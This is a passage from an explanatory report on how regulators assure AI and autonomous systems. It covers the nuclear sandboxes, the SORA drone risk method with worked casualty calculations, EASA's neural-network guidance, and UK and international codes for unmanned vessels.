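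To show at the start, with 95% confidence, that a system detects at least 90% of defects, a developer needs it to find 29 in a row. A system that found exactly 90% of defects would do this less than 5% of the time, because 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047. The 29 defects must be typical of real ones, and they are hard to collect because good welding produces few defects. ONR suggests that developers consider early on whether synthetic images or images from other industries would be good enough.

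The developers also trained and tested their models only on images of defects, so they could measure how many defects the system found but not how often it raised a false alarm over a sound weld. ONR warned that designers have to balance false alarms, which cause extra work, against missed defects, which create danger.

Suppose 1,000 films include 20 serious defects. At 90% detection, the system misses two and clears those films. A radiographer who rechecks 5% of the cleared films has a 1-in-20 chance of finding each missed defect. The rechecks would catch so few that the system could start missing twice as many defects for a long time before anyone noticed. The existing industry standard is also 90%, so the new process might be no worse than the old one. But the licensee would have to show that, and could not rely on the sampling to make up for a poor system.

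**Performance in the future.** A change of camera, material or welding method can invalidate earlier tests. Retesting everything after each small change would be slow and expensive, so ONR wants developers to decide in advance how they will assess a change and how much retesting it requires. A system moved to a new use needs a fresh assessment, although the team can carry over general lessons.

ONR also suggested that operators learn from early service. For example, they could begin waste sorting with strict extra checks, record how often the AI is wrong, and relax the checks that prove unnecessary. This works only if designers leave space for the extra checks, which can't easily be added to a plant built without it.

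Several findings concerned suppliers and staff more than algorithms. Licensees must understand what they buy, but few people in the nuclear industry know enough about AI to judge a supplier's product. Suppliers may refuse to reveal how they trained a model because they regard that information as intellectual property. And if radiographers look at fewer films, they may gradually lose the skill they need when the AI fails or is unavailable. The 2021 white paper has principles on transparency, but it does not help a licensee whose supplier will not disclose the training data.

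### How far the sandbox result goes

The main result in 2026 was that participants found "no fundamental reasons" why the proposed uses would be incompatible with existing regulation. This is a modest finding, since they did not conclude that any of the systems was safe. They had limited information, and one of the training datasets did not exist yet. In some proposals, the AI also mattered little to safety because other steps would catch many of its mistakes. ONR said that the report was not a formal regulatory position and that a separate team would assess any real application.

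The project covered only supervised learning. Each system did one task and stopped learning before it went into service. A radiographer can look at a film and judge whether the software was right. Nobody can check a general-purpose model so simply, and the result does not extend to such models.

Seven months was also too short for the regulators to study other industry examples in detail, invite more suppliers and outside experts, or cover topics beyond those chosen for the deep dives. The companies had only limited input into the final report. ONR did not think these limits undermined the project, but suppliers were best placed to say whether they would share their training data.

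Funding is another obstacle because both sandboxes depended on competitive government grants, which may not arrive when a company has something to test. ONR has suggested that the industry could pay, companies could run their own sandboxes and invite regulators to contribute, or regulators could offer a lighter exercise to look for fundamental flaws early in a design.

### What a mock case finds and misses

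Principles that are listed separately can conflict when a safety case applies them to a single design. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, though it does not discuss it as a conflict. An imaginary inspection robot patrols a nuclear store. It slows down if radiation passes a first threshold, and if radiation passes a second, it halts and waits for someone to recover it. In both modes the robot ignores its operator, so that nobody can override the safety response.

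That rule protects the robot from a careless command. It also leaves the robot in a highly radioactive spot when an operator might have driven it out, and someone may have to go in to fetch it. The white paper has sensible principles on both remote control and safe recovery, but the designer still has to decide which commands the robot will accept after it halts. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found with an imaginary robotics company that working through a case can change the design as well as the argument.

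A mock case lacks the evidence a real one would need. The pond case has placeholders instead of test reports and design documents, and it assumes that an earlier study found an autonomous robot to be the best option. On a real site, that study might have found that a remote-controlled boat was better. The case for the 2025 inspection robot has placeholders too, for evidence that would come from monitoring the robot in service. An argument can therefore look complete when nobody knows whether the tests would succeed.

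The people who take part also limit what a mock case can prove. Dennis helped write both the white paper and the pond case, so the case does not show that a developer who had never met the authors could follow the principles. In the sandboxes, the companies and experts who wanted to use AI proposed the uses, and they had little reason to offer their weakest ideas. However, the Civil Aviation Authority, which had run sandboxes for three years, had told ONR to expect many proposals to fail.

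None of the three trials followed a machine into service, so there is no record of how well the mock cases predicted the problems of real ones. ONR plans to return to the companies in early 2027 to see how far the weld and waste systems have progressed.

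## Scaling the evidence to the risk: drones and aviation

The second nuclear sandbox took seven months to cover three proposed uses of AI. Aviation authorities cannot give that much attention to every company that wants to fly a drone along a power line. They need a method that a small operator can use to work out how much evidence to produce, and that gives roughly the same answer when assessors in different countries apply it.

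Drone regulators' main method for matching evidence to risk is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), from the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), an international group of aviation authorities. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) sets out the current version, 2.5. Authorities sort drone flights into three categories. "Open" flights carry little risk and need no individual approval, while "certified" flights are treated much like those of crewed aircraft. SORA covers the "specific" category in between, where the operator must assess the risk and apply for an authorisation.

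JARUS set numerical targets for its general aim that drones should endanger other people no more than crewed aviation does. The target for people on the ground is less than one death per million flight hours. The target for collisions with crewed aircraft is less than one per 10 million hours where pilots mostly look out for each other, and less than one per billion hours where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart.

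These targets are the same for every flight in the category, but the amount of evidence required varies, because a drone that crashes in an empty field seldom hurts anyone. An operator flying over a city has to provide much more evidence than one flying at a closed test range, even if both use the same drone.

### How the method works

The operator first describes the flight, including the space the drone will use and a buffer of ground around it where the drone should come down if the pilot loses control. The operator then rates two risks.

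The ground risk class runs from 1 to 10. It depends on the drone's size, its maximum speed and the highest population density beneath the flight or in the buffer. The operator can lower the class with precautions such as a parachute. If the class is still above 7, the flight is outside SORA.

The air risk class runs from a to d and reflects how often the drone would meet a crewed aircraft. Class a is for airspace that crewed aircraft hardly ever use. Operators can lower the air risk class too, for example by flying at quieter times.

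A table combines the two classes into a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL), from I to VI. The higher the level, the less often the operator is allowed to lose control of the flight. The level also determines how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, on matters such as crew training, maintenance, the radio link and drone design.

JARUS calls this strictness "robustness". It combines integrity, which is how much a precaution reduces the risk, with assurance, which is how certain anyone can be that it does. For low assurance, the operator declares that the precaution is good enough. For medium, the operator supplies evidence, usually from tests or past flights, and for high, a competent third party checks the claim. The overall robustness is the lower of the two ratings, so an excellent parachute supported only by a declaration has low robustness. It would not reduce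 the ground risk class, because parachutes need at least medium robustness to count.

JARUS also recommends that the operator pause before collecting most of its evidence. By then the operator has worked out its requirements and how it proposes to meet them, so the authority can say whether it agrees in principle. This avoids months of testing for the wrong assurance level.

### One flight through the tables

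Suppose a company wants to inspect a power line with a fixed-wing drone that has a wingspan of 2.5 metres, weighs 10 kilograms and can reach 30 metres per second. It will fly below 500 feet in uncontrolled airspace, away from airports, over farmland and scattered houses. For most of the route, it will be out of the pilot's sight. The most crowded stretch has 300 people per square kilometre.

| Step | What applies | Result |
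|---|---|---|
| Ground risk | Up to 3 metres and 35 m/s; fewer than 500 people per km² | Class 5 |
| Ground precautions | The drone is unlikely to break through a roof, so buildings shelter people | Class 4 |
| Air risk | Low flight over countryside in uncontrolled airspace | Class b |
| Avoiding other aircraft | Air risk class b, with the drone out of the pilot's sight | Low requirement |
| Assurance level | Ground class 4 and air class b | SAIL III |
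| Containment | Nearby land averages 1,000 people per km², with no crowds of 40,000 or more | Low requirement |

To meet the low requirement for avoiding other aircraft, the company needs technology that helps the pilot detect them. The drone could then avoid them by descending quickly to a height that crewed aircraft never use.

Containment concerns drones that fly away. JARUS assumes that a runaway drone could travel for three minutes at full speed, which for this drone is 30 metres per second × 180 seconds = 5,400 metres. The company must therefore check the average population density within 5.4 kilometres of the flight. It uses the average rather than the highest density because a runaway drone could go in any direction.

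The assurance level then sets the robustness of the 17 objectives. Counting the entries in JARUS's table shows how quickly the demands grow.

| SAIL | Not required | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| II | 6 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| III | 1 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| IV | 0 | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| V | 0 | 0 | 3 | 14 |
| VI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

For the power line flight, the only requirement set at "high" is the one for operating procedures, which a third party must check. The company does not have to show that a recognised airworthiness standard covers the drone's essential components.

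The company could reduce its work by adding a parachute with medium robustness. This would lower the ground class to 3 and the assurance level to II, where most objectives need a declaration at most. But if the route ran through busier airspace in class c, the level would be IV with or without the parachute, because a parachute doesn't reduce the risk of hitting another aircraft.

### The casualty model

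The ground risk classes come from a calculation of how many people a crash would kill. Its main ingredient is the critical area, the patch of ground where the crash would kill anyone standing there. EASA's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, gives the formula for a drone between 1 and 8 metres across:

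*A* = 0.6 × [2*r*(*g* + *s*) + π*r*²]

For the power line drone, the terms are:

- *r* is half the wingspan plus the radius of a person, 1.25 + 0.3 = 1.55 metres.
- *g* is the distance the drone covers between head height and the ground. With a descent angle of 35 degrees and a person 1.8 metres tall, this is 1.8 ÷ tan 35° = 2.6 metres.
- *s* is how far the drone slides before it is too slow to kill. The model assumes that it keeps 65% of its horizontal speed on impact and that friction then slows it. A 10-kilogram drone falls below the lethal limit of 290 joules at 7.6 metres per second, after sliding 13.4 metres.

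The factor of 0.6 allows for obstacles that stop the drone early. The critical area is therefore about 34 square metres. At 300 people per square kilometre, it contains 0.01 people on average, so about one crash in 100 would kill someone. The credit for sheltering assumes that buildings protect nine people in ten, which lowers the estimate to one crash in 1,000.

According to a comment published by EASA, one death should be expected for about every 1,000 losses of control at SAIL III. To meet the target of one death per million flight hours, the operator can therefore lose control no more than once per 1,000 hours. The power line flight is almost exactly on target.

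Each step up the ground risk scale means ten times as many people in the critical area. If *N* is the average number of people there, the class before rounding is 7 + log₁₀*N*. This matches *Example 1* in the documentation for CasEx, the software behind the model, in which a drone with a critical area of 84 square metres flies over 3,000 people per square kilometre. *N* is then 0.25 and the formula gives 6.4, which the operator rounds up to 7.

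The published table is more lenient than this formula. A drone at the upper limits of the power line drone's cell would have a critical area of 65 square metres and fly over nearly 500 people per square kilometre. With the same credit for sheltering, the formula gives about three deaths per million hours, three times the target. Part of the difference is deliberate. The CasEx source code for an earlier form of the table subtracts 0.3 from every class, which halves the calculated risk. This compensates for cautious assumptions elsewhere, such as the assumption that the whole flight takes place over the most crowded part of the route.

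### What researchers, regulators and companies contributed

The casualty model is the clearest contribution from research. Anders la Cour-Harbo of Aalborg University in Denmark had already published a way to calculate the chance that a falling drone kills someone. In *Quantifying Risk of Ground Impact Fatalities for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2018), he pointed out that expressing this risk as a number makes it possible to compare drones with crewed aviation. He is a listed contributor to SORA, and JARUS's *CasEx* cites two of his later papers, one on falling drones and one on obstacles. *CasEx* also draws on American work on crash lethality and safety at military test ranges. A JARUS subgroup on quantitative methods wrote the model and published the code, so outsiders can recalculate the tables.

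Academics were otherwise a small minority. Most of the people JARUS lists came from aviation authorities, but many were from companies that make or fly drones, including DJI, Zipline and Amazon Prime Air. An official at the Swiss civil aviation office (FOCA) and a representative of the drone delivery company Wing jointly led the team for the main text and several annexes. A researcher at the German aerospace centre DLR has led the whole working group since December 2022.

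Some people also moved from regulators to companies. EASA's *SORA v2.0 to v2.5* (2023), a set of consultation slides, lists FOCA staff as the leaders of two annexes, one on precautions on the ground and one on the safety objectives. By their last contribution, one leader worked for the drone maker Wingtra and the other for Wing. The working group's previous head also moved from FOCA to a consultancy.

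JARUS doesn't record who wrote which passage, so nobody can tell from the text whether the companies changed it. Some of the changes in version 2.5 benefited operators. EASA notes that the old version was sometimes more conservative, particularly on containment. These changes could reflect pressure from industry or several years of experience with rules that were stricter than necessary. Companies also supplied knowledge that regulators lacked, since many of the 17 objectives concern how people design, maintain and fly drones every day.

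### How Europe and the UK adopted it

JARUS cannot make law. It released the first public version of SORA in June 2017 and version 2.0 in January 2019. Later that year, EASA made SORA an acceptable means of compliance with the EU's drone regulation, which is a published way to satisfy a legal requirement. An operator may propose another way.

Version 2.5 followed a similar process. JARUS consulted the public on a draft until March 2023 and published the final text in May 2024. EASA then consulted its advisory bodies and received 855 comments, according to its *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025). Most were requests to clarify responsibilities without changing the requirements. Some were suggestions for improving the method, but EASA left those for version 3.0 because most commenters wanted the European text to stay close to the JARUS one.

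EASA published its version on 29 September 2025. National authorities could keep accepting applications under the old version for a while, and Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025) set a deadline of 31 March 2026.

EASA made few changes, but two affect how much evidence an operator needs. It removed JARUS's detailed cybersecurity requirements because it found them disproportionate to the risk, though it still recommends a check for vulnerabilities above SAIL III. It also tied the assurance levels to its own approvals. Up to SAIL III, the evidence on a drone's design is mostly declarations. At SAIL IV, the designer needs a verification report from EASA, and at SAIL V and VI, a type certificate like the one for a crewed aircraft. If the power line company moved its route into busier airspace, it would therefore need a drone whose design EASA had reviewed.

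In Britain, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) wrote its own edition, UK SORA, which took effect on 23 April 2025, according to sUAS News' *Publication of CAP722B Edition 5, UK SORA AMC/GM and RPC AMC/GM* (2025). According to the CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, the regulator treats an application that follows UK SORA as meeting the JARUS safety target, and therefore the British regulation.

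EASA's note has no figures on how many flights authorities approved under the first version. To evaluate the new version, EASA plans to collect the number of authorisations from national authorities, along with feedback and incident reports.

### Criticisms of SORA

The argument rests on the calculation for the ground and on the claim that an operator who meets the 17 objectives at SAIL III will lose control no more than once in 1,000 hours. JARUS offers no calculation for this claim. It describes the assurance level as "not quantitative" and the objectives as the collected experience of many experts. The objectives are sensible, but their link to the safety target is a matter of judgement. The incident reports that EASA wants from operators could be used to test this link, if operators also report their flight hours.

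The air risk classes are weaker still, because they give only a qualitative description of how often aircraft encounter each other. JARUS warns that local conditions, such as a special event, can make a class wrong, and it lets authorities raise the class. A more accurate air risk model is one of the main aims of version 3.0.

Population figures can make ground risk hard to estimate. *Data-driven risk analysis of unmanned aircraft system operations* (2022) observes that earlier studies counted people where they live, which may misstate who is at risk during the day. A business park that looks empty on a census map can hold thousands of people at noon. Under EASA's approach, authorities can assign such places a high density and then give extra credit to an operator who shows that few people will be there at the time of the flight. Version 2.5 of SORA also replaced verbal descriptions of population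 density with numbers. In *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem*, Cernan, Denele and Markert called the new version a huge improvement but argued that this step needs one more fix. They work for a consultancy and a drone company, so they see the method from the applicant's side.

Opinions differ on whether the model is too cautious. EASA accepts that its standard values may be too conservative for some drones, particularly those just over a size limit. A drone 3.4 metres across falls into the column for drones of up to 8 metres, which raises its risk class by one. If the operator calculates a critical area of 62 square metres, below the 65 allowed for a 3-metre drone, EASA lets the operator use the 3-metre column. In an EASA reply document, a commenter argued that the guidelines might not be conservative, because they leave out some of the bad conditions in which operators lose control.

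Andrew Shelley, who proposed an alternative model, objected that SORA's ground risk keeps rising even when the chance of death does not, according to CUAS Hub's *Ground Risk Model for UAVs*. The critical area partly justifies this rise, because a 5-kilogram drone and a 500-kilogram one may both kill anyone they hit, but the larger one sweeps more ground and can hit more people.

The full process takes considerable effort for a small company. The main text has 57 pages, most of the detailed criteria are in annexes, and the European edition has 204 pages. Authorities have ready-made assessments for common kinds of flight, so many operators can avoid the full process. EASA also provides an online calculator for the critical area. For flights within the pilot's sight at SAIL I or II, an authority may now approve the operation based on a table showing how the operator complies, without receiving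 the operations manual.

EASA adopted version 2.5 partly to make assessors more consistent, because it concluded that ambiguous passages in the old text would lead countries to apply the regulation differently. The new text is clearer, but EASA acknowledges that member states still define some kinds of airspace differently. JARUS was still preparing its guidance for authorities when version 2.5 came out. A good test of consistency would be to give the same application to several authorities and compare the assurance levels they assign.

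### Neural networks in aircraft

JARUS designed SORA for all levels of automation, but none of its 17 objectives specifically covers software that learned its behaviour from data. A neural network used to detect other aircraft would come under general objectives such as system safety and reliability.

For decades, crewed aviation has set stricter requirements for software whose failure would be more serious. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, a developer must meet 71 objectives if a failure could be catastrophic but only 26 if the effects would be minor. Many of the objectives require the developer to trace code back to a requirement. Nobody can do that for a neural network, because its behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers learned in training, and no single number corresponds to a requirement.

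EASA worked with Daedalean, a Swiss company developing camera-based systems for pilots, to find a substitute. Their joint report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, appeared in March 2020. Its example was a system that guides an aircraft to a runway. A second report, in May 2021, used a system that detects other aircraft.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V that runs down from requirements to code, then up again through tests. EASA and Daedalean turned the V into a W by adding steps for data and training in the middle. The developer sets requirements for the data, trains the neural network and verifies the result. The developer then converts the network to run on the aircraft's computer and verifies it again, because the conversion can change its behaviour.

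The reports also discuss how far good results on test data carry over to flight. Suppose a developer tests a finished network on *n* independent images that are typical of real use. A standard statistical bound puts the chance that the measured error rate is off by more than *ε* at no more than 2e^(−2*nε*²). The developer therefore needs about 18,400 images to be 95% confident that the measured rate is within one percentage point of the true rate. Testing this way is feasible for an error rate of a few per cent, but not for the very rare failures that matter most in aviation.

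Daedalean was a company with a product to certify, and its influence shows most clearly in the assumption that a neural network would be used. EASA and Daedalean started from there and worked out what evidence the network would need, whereas the nuclear white paper, written by academics and inspectors, advised developers to use machine learning only where necessary. EASA and Daedalean concentrated on networks that interpret images and stop learning before they enter service, the kind Daedalean made. Commercial interest doesn't explain their attention to data, however, since AMLAS, which was written by academics, also gives data its own stage.

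EASA drew on this work in its own guidance. A concept paper from December 2021 covered machine learning that assists people, and a second edition in March 2024 added systems that work in a team with them. EASA left more autonomous systems and software that keeps learning in service for later. Both editions scale the evidence to the system's role and the severity of a failure, much as Adelard's grid does for nuclear sites.

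A research project called MLEAP supplied some of the missing methods. Its partners were also mostly from industry. They were Airbus Protect, a safety consultancy owned by Airbus; Numalis, a software company; and LNE, the French national testing laboratory. The project, which ended in 2024, studied how to show that data is complete and representative, and that a model is robust and will work on new data. It tried methods on speech recognition for air traffic control, visual inspection of aircraft and collision avoidance.

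In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on turning its concept papers into formal specifications for trustworthy AI, with acceptable means of compliance. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are jointly writing an industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, that is meant to provide the detailed engineering process. Their joint committee began work in 2019 and includes manufacturers, suppliers and regulators. At the end of 2025 the standard was still a draft, so developers who wanted to certify a neural network had EASA's guidance but no finished equivalent of DO-178C.

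## Writing for offshore work and ships, where several authorities share the job

Suppose a company wants to inspect the foundations of an offshore wind turbine with an underwater robot. It plans to lower the robot from a small uncrewed boat, which an operator would steer from an office on land. Several organisations would each judge part of the job's safety, whereas on a nuclear site ONR would judge all of it.

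| Organisation | Main concern | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Safety Executive (HSE) | Workers on the turbine and in the office | Enforces workplace safety law |
| Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA), the UK's ship safety regulator | The boat and the people who operate it | Sets the rules for certificates and can detain a vessel |
| Certifying authority | Whether the boat meets the MCA's rules | Issues the certificate |
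| Harbour authority | Boats in and around the port | Makes local bylaws |
| Insurer | Likely claims | Can refuse cover or attach conditions |

Certifying authorities are bodies that the MCA authorises to examine small vessels for a fee. Some are classification societies, private organisations that write technical rules for ships and offshore structures and certify that owners have met them.

These responsibilities overlap. In *MGN 703 Information concerning the training and competence of remote operators*, the MCA applies the training and certification requirements for crewed vessels to people who steer a boat from land. It also refers their employers to HSE's advice on fatigue. The company may therefore have to make much the same argument several times in different forms. A text that all these organisations accept would save the company work, but might have to leave out details on which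 they differ.

### A safety argument for underwater robots

The ORCA Hub (Offshore Robotics for Certification of Assets) was a British research programme set up alongside RAIN. It developed robots to help certify structures such as oil platforms and wind turbines. A robot inspecting such a structure for cracks must detect them without damaging the structure.

ORCA and Dstl funded work on how to argue that a robot is safe when it uses machine learning to interpret what it sees. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) connects the safety of a whole vehicle to the error rate of its image classifier.

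The developer first has a team of specialists go through the vehicle's functions with guide words such as "too much", "too little" and "no", and ask what could happen in each case. The team then draws a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of component failures that could lead to an accident. The team can then work backwards from a tolerable accident rate to calculate how often the classifier is allowed to be wrong.

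The developer then estimates how often the classifier will actually be wrong. Dong and colleagues define this as the probability *λ* of misclassifying a random input:

*λ* = ∫ *I*(*x*) *Op*(*x*) d*x*

Here *I*(*x*) is 1 if the classifier gets input *x* wrong and 0 otherwise. *Op*(*x*) is the operational profile, which describes how likely each input is in service. In practice, the developer divides the possible inputs into small regions, estimates the error rate in each and weights it by how often the vehicle will encounter inputs from that region.

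A simplified example with three kinds of image shows why the weights matter.

| Conditions | Error rate | Share of images at site A | Share of images at site B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear water | 0.1% | 80% | 30% |
| Murky water | 1% | 15% | 50% |
| Heavy marine growth | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| Overall error rate | | 0.73% | 2.53% |

If the fault tree allows an error rate of 1%, the vehicle is good enough for site A but not for site B, even though it runs the same software at both. A certificate for the classifier alone would not show this difference.

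Within each small region, the method checks that the label is correct as well as consistent. The developer assumes that every image in the region has the same correct label as the image at its centre. Dong and colleagues support this assumption with earlier research on real image datasets, which found that images of different things were much further apart than the size of the regions normally used in robustness studies.

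The method suits projects overseen by several authorities because it does not fix the definition of "safe enough". British regulators would apply the ALARP test. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and American regulators ask whether a new medical device is substantially equivalent to one already sold. A developer could use the same estimate of *λ* under any of these rules and change only the claim at the top of the argument.

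Dong and colleagues think average human performance is the most promising benchmark for many learning systems. An offshore developer, for example, might compare its robot with a diver. But under British law, a robot as safe as a diver could still fail the ALARP test if a cheap extra sonar would make it safer.

The estimate also rests on assumptions that are hard to meet at sea. The operational profile comes from a dataset, possibly the one used for training, which may not resemble the place where the robot will work. The calculation treats successive inputs as independent, although consecutive video frames are similar. The researchers tested the method on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle, but not on a robot in the sea.

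Researchers from three universities and Dstl, which does not certify commercial vessels, wrote the paper without help from any classification society or safety regulator. No British rule for unmanned vessels requires the method. Classification societies had meanwhile written their own documents, and a respondent to an MCA consultation in 2022 recommended those of ABS, Bureau Veritas and DNV. A developer can use the method to organise its evidence, but an assessor does not have to accept it.

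### An industry code with no legal force

Companies that build and run unmanned boats wanted guidance sooner than the law could provide it. Some of these companies and other maritime organisations formed the UK Maritime Autonomous Systems Regulatory Working Group, which drafted a voluntary code of practice. The MCA reviewed the first version before its launch in November 2017, according to the law firm HFW's *Autonomous vessels* (2017). The agency therefore had less responsibility for the code than ONR's staff had for the nuclear white paper, which they co-authored.

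The second and third versions of the UK industry code of practice for maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS) came out in November 2018 and November 2019, according to RIB and HSC's *New 2021 Guidance on Autonomous Vessels*. The fifth followed in November 2021, and the eighth, the Society of Maritime Industries' *MASS UK Industry Conduct Principles and Code of Practice* (2024), in November 2024.

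The eighth version lists about 60 contributing organisations, including boat makers, universities, the classification societies Lloyd's Register and Bureau Veritas, and two mutual insurers for shipowners. It also lists the Department for Transport, but not the MCA, which the department oversees.

The code deals mainly with vessels under 24 metres long and covers topics from design and cyber security to salvage. Its drafters tried to match the safety level of existing international rules and to align it with Lloyd's Register's code for unmanned vessels. They also hoped that national authorities would base their instructions to certifying bodies on the code.

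Customers gave the code some practical force before any regulator did. Maritime UK's *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships Industry Conduct Principles & Code of Practice* says many manufacturers reported that clients required compliance with the code in contract negotiations. Maritime UK, the industry's umbrella body, published the code, so it had a reason to advertise this success. Still, the example shows how a voluntary code can matter where no single regulator covers the whole job, because a buyer can write it into a contract and refuse a boat that does not comply.

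### What passed into the Workboat Code

The third edition of the Workboat Code came into force in British law on 13 December 2023. It covers commercial workboats and pilot boats, generally those under 24 metres. Annex 2 sets requirements for remotely operated boats with nobody on board, which the MCA had previously assessed case by case. In its *Consultation document*, the agency said that full written standards should shorten these assessments.

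A vessel certified under the code must meet its mandatory requirements, and a breach can lead to detention or prosecution. As the MCA described the scheme in the consultation, an owner could choose to comply with ordinary merchant shipping law instead.

Some of the industry code's subject matter reached Annex 2 through the consultation. Respondents asked the Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA) to add the code's table of voyage data to be recorded and to follow its approach to data security, data format and system testing. The MCA replied to both requests that it had "clarified" the text to incorporate the feedback. The final annex covers voyage data recording, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *MCA's new rules for remotely operated unmanned vessels come into force*. This suggests that the code influenced the annex on one topic, but it is far from showing that the MCA turned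 the code into law.

The agency also rejected some of the industry's requests. Respondents wanted it to use "MASS", but it kept "remotely operated unmanned vessel" because international definitions were still changing. It restricted towing and lifting despite objections that boats already did this work. The company inspecting the turbine would need a lifting device to lower its robot. A certifying authority may permit one for survey equipment, but for any other load the company must ask the MCA.

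Certifying authorities and industry representatives helped develop the new edition through technical working groups, according to the MCA's impact assessment, *Workboat Code Edition 3* (2022). They did not control the text, though. In the *Workboat Code Edition 3 Consultation Feedback*, one respondent complained that the MCA had ignored the working group's objections to renumbering the sections. The MCA replied that only 18 of 63 responses found the new structure unhelpful, and only seven of those blamed the numbering.

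Since 2023, regulation has also influenced the voluntary code. The Society of Maritime Industries describes the Workboat Code as particularly relevant to unmanned vessels, and the voluntary code's drafters plan to update it as the MCA develops its policies.

### Goals that competing certifiers must interpret

The MCA wrote Annex 2 mainly as goals so that it would not hold back new designs. Several respondents thought this left certifying authorities too much to decide. They complained of vague language and of requirements that had no performance standard. One warned that vague rules could cause a "race to the bottom on safety" because certifying authorities compete for customers.

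This problem is less serious in nuclear regulation, where ONR's inspectors interpret the goals themselves and a licensee cannot choose another regulator. The boat's owner, however, can go to another certifying authority if the first asks for too much. A shared text therefore needs firmer benchmarks when several paid assessors apply it.

As a remedy, another respondent suggested that the MCA state, for each requirement, the goal, how well a vessel must achieve it and one accepted way of doing so. An owner with a different design could then show that it was equally safe. The agency replied only that it had written the annex as goals to avoid stifling innovation. This did not address the suggestion, which would have kept the goals.

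The scope of the annex was also unclear. Respondents asked how much autonomy it allowed, since a remotely operated boat may also follow a route or hold its position by itself. The MCA answered that the annex covered "an autonomous vessel which is remotely operated" with nobody on board. A designer could not tell from this answer which decisions the software may make. Respondents also asked whether certifying authorities had to check the control room as well as the boat, and the MCA replied only that the code made the roles clear.

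In other places the draft was too specific. It required any fire bucket on an unmanned boat to be secured before departure. Some respondents found this odd, and one suggested a general rule about loose items. One respondent warned that developers of very small boats would struggle to find space for all the equipment in the draft, and Lloyd's Register asked for requirements proportionate to the risk.

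Under a general exemption in force since 31 December 2024, the MCA allows unmanned boats from 2.5 metres to just under 4.5 metres long to operate without an MCA certificate if they meet set conditions, according to *MGN 705 (M) Amendment 1 Remotely operated unmanned vessels (ROUVs)* (2026). Length is easy to measure but is a cruder guide to risk than the combination of size, speed and surroundings that drone authorities use.

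The MCA handled technical standards more flexibly. It moved most references to guidance out of the code and into a separate notice, which it can update without changing the code. For software, *MIN 698 Amendment 1 (M) Workboat Code Edition 3* lists general standards such as IEC 61508, which engineers developed for conventional programmable systems. However, the MCA has to keep the notice current. Amendment 1 expired at the end of 2025, and the MCA published its replacement, *MIN 698 Amendment 2 (M) Workboat Code Edition 3*, in June 2026.

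### The international code for autonomous ships

Larger ships cross borders, so national codes can conflict. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships at a meeting from 13 to 22 May 2026. More than 100 governments, companies, academic bodies and other organisations took part in the negotiations, according to the MCA's *Global cooperation brings breakthrough on first international Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026).

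The code is not mandatory. It covers remotely operated and autonomous cargo ships under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, which generally excludes cargo ships below 500 gross tonnage, so the turbine company's boat would still come under national rules.

IMO members next have to agree on how to collect experience with the voluntary code, and will use that experience to write a mandatory one. The timetable has already slipped. In 2024 the industry group expected the voluntary code in 2025 and the mandatory one in 2028, but The News International's *First global rulebook for autonomous ships to arrive on July 1* (2026) gives 2032 for the mandatory code.

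Classification societies helped draft the IMO's MASS Code. In February 2026 their international association joined Spain, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom in submitting *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026). They had checked the draft for inconsistencies and proposed replacement wording for some sections. In a sense, governments and the bodies that would later assess ships were writing the code together, though the IMO's member states took the final decision.

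The long negotiation also changed what people expected the code to cover. Kei (2026), in *MASS Momentum*, observes that attention has moved from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported operations. He is a vice president of the classification society ABS, which stands to gain work from certifying such ships. Like Annex 2, the code is based on goals, so national authorities and classification societies will have to decide what meets them. The trial period will be most useful if they publish those decisions, because otherwise two societies could interpret the same goal differently for years.

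### Six bodies and three questions

CRADLE, a research partnership between the University of Manchester and the engineering company Amentum, hosted the Manchester workshop of 2 September 2024 to look for common ground across whole industries. Speakers came from HSE, ONR, the MCA, the Environment Agency, the Civil Aviation Authority and the Rail Safety and Standards Board, which writes standards for Britain's railways. None of these six organisations is a classification society or an insurer.

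The organisers asked three questions about autonomous inspection robots:

1. What makes it hard to assure their safety?
2. What evidence should an assurance case contain?
3. How should the case differ from one for a machine with a human operator?

The six talks mainly covered the first two. Mixed groups then discussed all three, using a railway robot, a nuclear robot, a pair of underwater robots and a firefighting drone as examples.

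The participants agreed that they wanted hazard analysis, compliance with standards, and a mixture of simulation, physical tests and trials in real conditions. They also expected proof that operators could intervene effectively, and plans for recovering a broken robot. For autonomous robots, they wanted the case to show how they would cope with unexpected events and failures when nobody was watching, for example by using hardware that compensates for software faults.

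Agreement at this level shows a developer which subjects to cover, but not how much evidence to collect. Abeywickrama and colleagues grouped the answers by theme to keep the six bodies anonymous. This may have helped officials speak freely, but a developer cannot tell whether a particular demand came from the regulator it has to satisfy.

Some of the shared expectations are harder to meet in one setting than another. An operator can usually stop a railway robot by radio. Radio waves travel poorly through seawater, so the operator of an underwater robot without a cable may not be able to intervene in time. A rule that operators must always be able to take over would exclude such robots, but a rule loose enough to admit them would give railway developers little guidance.

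### Reference assurance cases

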